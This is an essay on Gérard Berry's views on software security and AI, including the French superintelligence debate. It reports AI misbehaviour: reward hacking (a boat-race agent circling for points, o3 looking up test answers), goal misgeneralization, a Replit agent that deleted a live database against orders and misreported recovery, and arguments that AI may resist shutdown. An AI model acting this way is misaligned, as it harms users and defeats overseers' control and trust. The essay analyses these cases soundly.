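Berry's first remedy is education, for schoolchildren and for doctors, lawyers and journalists. Passwords are his simplest example. If a password is a birth date, a computer can try every possibility almost instantly, because there are fewer than 40,000 dates in a century. Twelve random letters give 26¹², or about 95 million billion, possibilities. Since nobody can remember many passwords like that, he recommends storing them in a program that opens with a single password.

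Berry also wants people who understand software on company boards. He said the attack on Saint-Gobain changed how its directors and chairman saw the problem. Directors who understand software would surely help, but good general management may not be enough. The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between how inspectors had rated an NHS trust's leadership and whether WannaCry infected it. The inspectors had not looked closely at leadership on cyber-security, which fits Berry's argument that boards need specific knowledge of software.

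The evidence for binding rules is stronger. Before WannaCry, the health service's IT body had inspected the security of 88 trusts. None passed, and it had no power to make them act. Berry called for stricter security requirements in 2019, and in 2023 he asked whether the law should impose security procedures, much as insurers make clients secure their buildings. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 partly does this. It will require makers of most connected products to design them securely and fix their flaws, with the main duties applying from December 2027. Cars and medical devices fall under separate rules.

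AI has meanwhile lowered the cost of finding and repairing software flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, finished a contest for AI systems that do this without human help. The finalists together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software. The average cost per task was about 152 dollars. AI systems have become much better at programming since then, and in 2026 far more people can run such a search.

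This weakens Berry's claim that it is too late for old software because rereading it is too hard. An AI system can do the tedious rereading. But attackers can run the same search, and they can also study a new update to find the hole it closes. Future victims will probably have less time than the English trusts, many of which did not install Microsoft's fix in the almost two months before WannaCry.

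Berry's decision to prioritize security therefore looks even better in 2026 than when he made it, partly because a technology he left off his list of dangers is making flaws easier for everyone to find. Safety increasingly depends on who repairs those flaws and how fast. If only the manufacturer can update a hospital's scanner, the hospital will still have to wait for the update or disconnect the scanner from the network.

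## Machine intelligence and superintelligence: what Berry has said and how it holds up

Berry's known remarks about AI are short, and he made several of them only because a listener asked.

### Miracles, fears and data

In the announcement of his last course, Berry complained that the main media all chase one subject at a time. He said they first covered 3D printers, which were supposed to revolutionise manufacturing and which nobody talks about any more, though they still exist. They then moved on to artificial intelligence, with miracles and fears that had little to do with reality. He added that machine learning was having impressive successes with images, translation and large data sets, but that newspapers were not really writing about those, though he thought public radio did much better. In the course summary published in 2022, Berry repeated the complaint and called the reality "indeed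 impressive".

Berry did not say which fears he meant. At a Sorbonne debate in March 2018, the journalist Nicolas Martin quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that a complete AI could redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. April, a French free-software association, transcribed the debate as *À quand un Nobel pour une Intelligence artificielle* (2018). Pointing to the image recognisers of 2018 does not answer Hawking, because he was talking about a machine that nobody had built.

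At the April 2019 seminar, Berry said he preferred the term "refocusing on data" to "artificial intelligence". His term suits an image recogniser, which engineers build from labelled pictures, better than it suits AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. Berry praised AlphaGo Zero the same day. A contributor to 1024 (2023) had the opposite complaint about "artificial intelligence". The contributor pointed out that nobody talks about artificial flight, and argued that people use the term "artificial intelligence" because they have not accepted losing their monopoly on intelligence.

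Berry also told the seminar that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, gave very good results but was still very far from true intelligence. He said scientists had only a very vague idea of why and how it worked. He did not define true intelligence, so it is hard to test his claim that deep learning was far from it.

The lack of theory did not seem to alarm Berry. In his February 2019 slides, he pointed out that engineers had also built engines, circuits and ordinary programs before they had good theories of them. He compared deep learning to SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a long logical formula true. SAT solvers work far better than theory would suggest, and nobody really knows why. But anyone can check a SAT solver's solution by putting the values back into the formula, while there is no such quick check for a program that classifies a mole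 as melanoma.

Berry himself overstated what AI could do in one of his examples, melanoma. He said that learning algorithms working from a phone photo had already proved better than a doctor at detecting it. Algorithms had matched or beaten dermatologists in experiments on selected images, but when Freeman and colleagues (2020) reviewed the studies of phone apps in *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, they concluded that people could not rely on the apps to catch every melanoma.

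### What he refused to rule out

When a participant in the 2019 seminar doubted that AI would replace human intelligence in many fields, Berry answered that calling something impossible is very imprudent. He said linguists had thought a machine could never translate properly, because language was specifically human, and they no longer say so. Go also had a reputation as unbeatable. Two months earlier, he had told a correspondent something similar about machine learning: "who really knows what it will be able to do or not?"

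He added some qualifications at the seminar. He said that a Go player can lose and start again, unlike in life, and that humans are good at inventing but often very mediocre the rest of the time. He also said that computers sorely lack humour, and thought it might take them the longest to master.

These remarks deserve as much weight as the complaint about the media. Anyone who cites Berry to show that superintelligence cannot happen has to account for them. But the remarks don't make superintelligence likely either, since translation and Go are examples picked after they succeeded. Berry also gives the example of 3D printers, where experts and journalists expected a revolution that mostly did not happen.

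### "Complètement con"

Berry's most quoted remark about machine minds is available mainly through other people. Opening the Sorbonne debate, Martin summarized Berry's view as being that the computer is dangerous because it is "complètement con", a rude way of saying completely stupid, and not because of some extra consciousness. The phrase reputedly comes from an interview in the weekly L'Obs.

Nicolas Rougier, a researcher at the French computing research institute Inria, uses the phrase differently in his slides *Une brève histoire de l'intelligence artificielle*. The slides introduce the singularity as the moment when computers would become more intelligent than us. Rougier answers "yes, but no", asks which intelligence people are talking about, and then cites Berry's verdict that the computer is completely stupid.

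That turns a warning into a reassurance. In Martin's version, computers are dangerous because they are stupid. A remark about the computers of the 2010s also can't establish what later ones will be like.

Berry takes no position on superintelligence, machine consciousness or human extinction in any of his known texts. He built much of his last course around bugs and attacks, which suggests that he found them more urgent. That does not mean he thinks superintelligence is impossible, and he may have no firm view.

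### Obedience without understanding

Berry's account of ordinary programs counts against the common idea, reflected in Rougier's use of the phrase, that a machine which only does what people tell it cannot itself be a danger. The Wednesday program followed its instructions exactly and produced a result nobody wanted. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine works too fast for people to step in, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

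Learned systems make the problem worse. To train one, engineers choose a score and let a training program adjust millions or billions of numbers in a neural network, a little at a time, to raise that score. The computer executes its instructions perfectly, but they only specify how to multiply, add and adjust, and the finished system's behavior depends on numbers that no person chose.

Clark and Amodei (2016), in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, described a system that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers trained the system to maximize those points. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and never finished the race, yet it scored on average about 20% more than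 human players. This was a specification error of the kind Berry describes, except that no one had programmed the boat to circle.

Scoring a system correctly does not ensure that it learns the intended goal either. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a system on a game in which the player must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same score as going to the coin.

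François Fleuret, a machine-learning researcher, explained to Nota (2023) why people use such systems anyway. In his analogy, billions of monkeys type programs at random until one of the programs happens to calculate square roots. You keep that program, although you do not understand it, because it works on thousands of test numbers, and Fleuret said these tests assure you statistically that it will work on others. Real training is much less random than this, but the reason for keeping the result is the same.

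They do, but only if the numbers it receives later resemble the test numbers, a condition that Ariane 5 broke. Jean Ponce, a professor at the École normale supérieure, made the same point at the Sorbonne debate, saying that machine learning works only if the data in use have the same distribution as the training data.

The best objection is that newer systems are less stupid in Berry's sense. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can usually interpret a badly worded request correctly, which prevents many ordinary misunderstandings. A good one would probably infer that the goal of a boat race is to finish. But it still may not act on that inference, because training rewards behavior that scores well, which can differ from what people want.

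### The French debate

Berry doesn't clearly belong to either side of the French argument over superintelligence. Hawking's fear depends on progress continuing at great speed, an assumption that Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI researcher who chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, attacked in *Le Mythe de la singularité* (2017). Ganascia argued that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, describes the past and cannot go on forever, and that more computing power is not the same as more intelligence. Berry's remarks at the 2019 seminar support Ganascia's argument. He said that the doubling was a decision the industry had made together, not a law of physics, and that the industry would probably run out of money before it reached physical limits.

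Ponce, who had known the field since the 1980s, saw no sign in 2018 that the singularity was any closer than it had been twenty years before. In his 2023 book *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine*, the philosopher Daniel Andler argues that intelligence is more than solving problems. People also have to cope with situations, which includes working out what matters in them, and nothing matters to a machine. He thinks even a superintelligence would probably never cross certain limits. Andler and Khamassi (2026) are a little more open in *Où nous mène l'intelligence artificielle d'aujourd'hui*, revised in October 2025. They say that general AI has not arrived and perhaps never will, but that other forms of artificial intelligence are emerging.

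The alarm comes mostly from abroad, though the French press has covered it extensively. According to 1024, Yoshua Bengio told Le Monde in April 2023 that he feared a loss of control, and a few days later Geoffrey Hinton described AI in Les Echos as a threat to humanity. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with the Frenchman Yann LeCun, who instead expected a new Enlightenment.

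One of Hinton's reasons fits a point Berry has made for years, that information, unlike matter, can be copied perfectly. Hinton told the BBC in May 2023 that many copies of a digital system can each learn something different and share it at once, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever one of them had learned. Berry used his point to explain the power of Booking.com and smartphones, but it explains equally well why machines might overtake people, who have to teach each other slowly.

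The two sides also disagree about whether a machine would want anything. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, said at the 2018 debate that machines have no body and so lack what Spinoza called *conatus*, a being's effort to go on existing. She largely agreed with Berry's "con", though she found it too strong for systems that beat humans at narrow tasks. Zador and LeCun's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) similarly argues that humans want to survive and dominate because natural selection made them that way, and that nobody needs to build those drives into a machine.

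Bengio answered in *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023) that no such instinct is necessary. A system that pursues almost any goal will do better if nobody switches it off, so it may resist being switched off. LeCun replies to this kind of argument that only a very stupid engineer would give a powerful machine a goal without safeguards.

Berry's experience seems to support Bengio here. Safeguards are part of a specification, and even very competent engineers get specifications wrong. LeCun can reply that engineers correct their mistakes, as they have with aircraft. That works as long as somebody is still able to correct the first bad mistake, so a lot depends on whether superintelligence would be more like Go, where you can lose and play again, or more like life, where you may not get another chance.

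Some sceptics also distrust the motives of those who spread the fear. Devillers suspected that the fear helped the businessman Elon Musk raise money. Benjamin Bayart, who campaigns for internet freedoms, said that the fantasies and the business had crowded out political questions, such as who owns the machines that users train for free. Bayart has a point about politics, but people with bad motives can still be right, and the suspicion does not fit everyone. Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

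Berry shares Ganascia's irritation with the media. His warning about the word "impossible" keeps him some distance from Andler's "probably never".

### His 2019 judgements in 2026

Berry's remark that a Go player can lose and start again explains much of what has happened since. Mathematics has the same advantage. A proof assistant shows clearly whether each attempt is correct, so a system can fail a million times with little harm and learn from it. Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system this way before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes another DeepMind system, which repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score best. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a famous method from 1969 needs. By late 2026, AI had also found proofs of famous open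 problems.

If true intelligence means solving hard problems, "very far" is now badly out of date. AlphaEvolve also weakens Berry's contrast between machines and humans, who are good at inventing, because it found the new method without being shown it.

AI does worse at work that has no automatic check. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the research group METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, 18 tasks from real software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR inspected was ready to use, because it lacked things like documentation. This fits Andler's view that machines lack the ability to decide what matters. But the gap may not last. Kwa and colleagues (2025), also at METR, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the length of tasks AI could complete, mostly software tasks, doubled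 about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The machine Hawking described, which redesigns itself, is partly real. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so it already helps to build its successors, and it has begun to improve how they are trained. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, though this cut the total training time by only 1%. Superintelligence has not arrived, and we can't tell from a result like this whether it will.

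Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, are a better test of the obedience argument. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model was asked to make a program faster. In one attempt, the model wrote code that looked up the correct answer, which the test had already calculated, and returned it. When METR asked, the model answered that this was not what the user wanted.

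In a worse case in July 2025, a coding agent sold by Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission, according to Fortune. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their agents had taken actions nobody intended.

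We cannot tell from single cases how often agents behave like this, and deleting a database takes no superhuman ability. But Berry's image of a stupid and obedient executor now fits only the computer, which carried out every instruction in its programs, while the agent ignored its user. He could still fairly blame people for the failure, since they trained the agent and gave it access. However, an engineer could find and correct the faulty line in the Wednesday program, and a trained network has no such line, which supports what Berry said in 2019 about how little scientists understand these systems. The remaining precautions are of a kind he would recognise from computer security, such as limiting an agent's access and putting the monitoring where the agent cannot change it.

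None of this evidence settles whether machines are conscious, because a system could prove a theorem or tell a user something false with or without having any experience. Devillers and Ponce said in 2018 that the machines of the time were not conscious. Rougier writes "we don't know" on his slide about the question, though he adds that a conscious machine would need a body. The obedience argument does not depend on the answer, because the customer would have lost his database either way.
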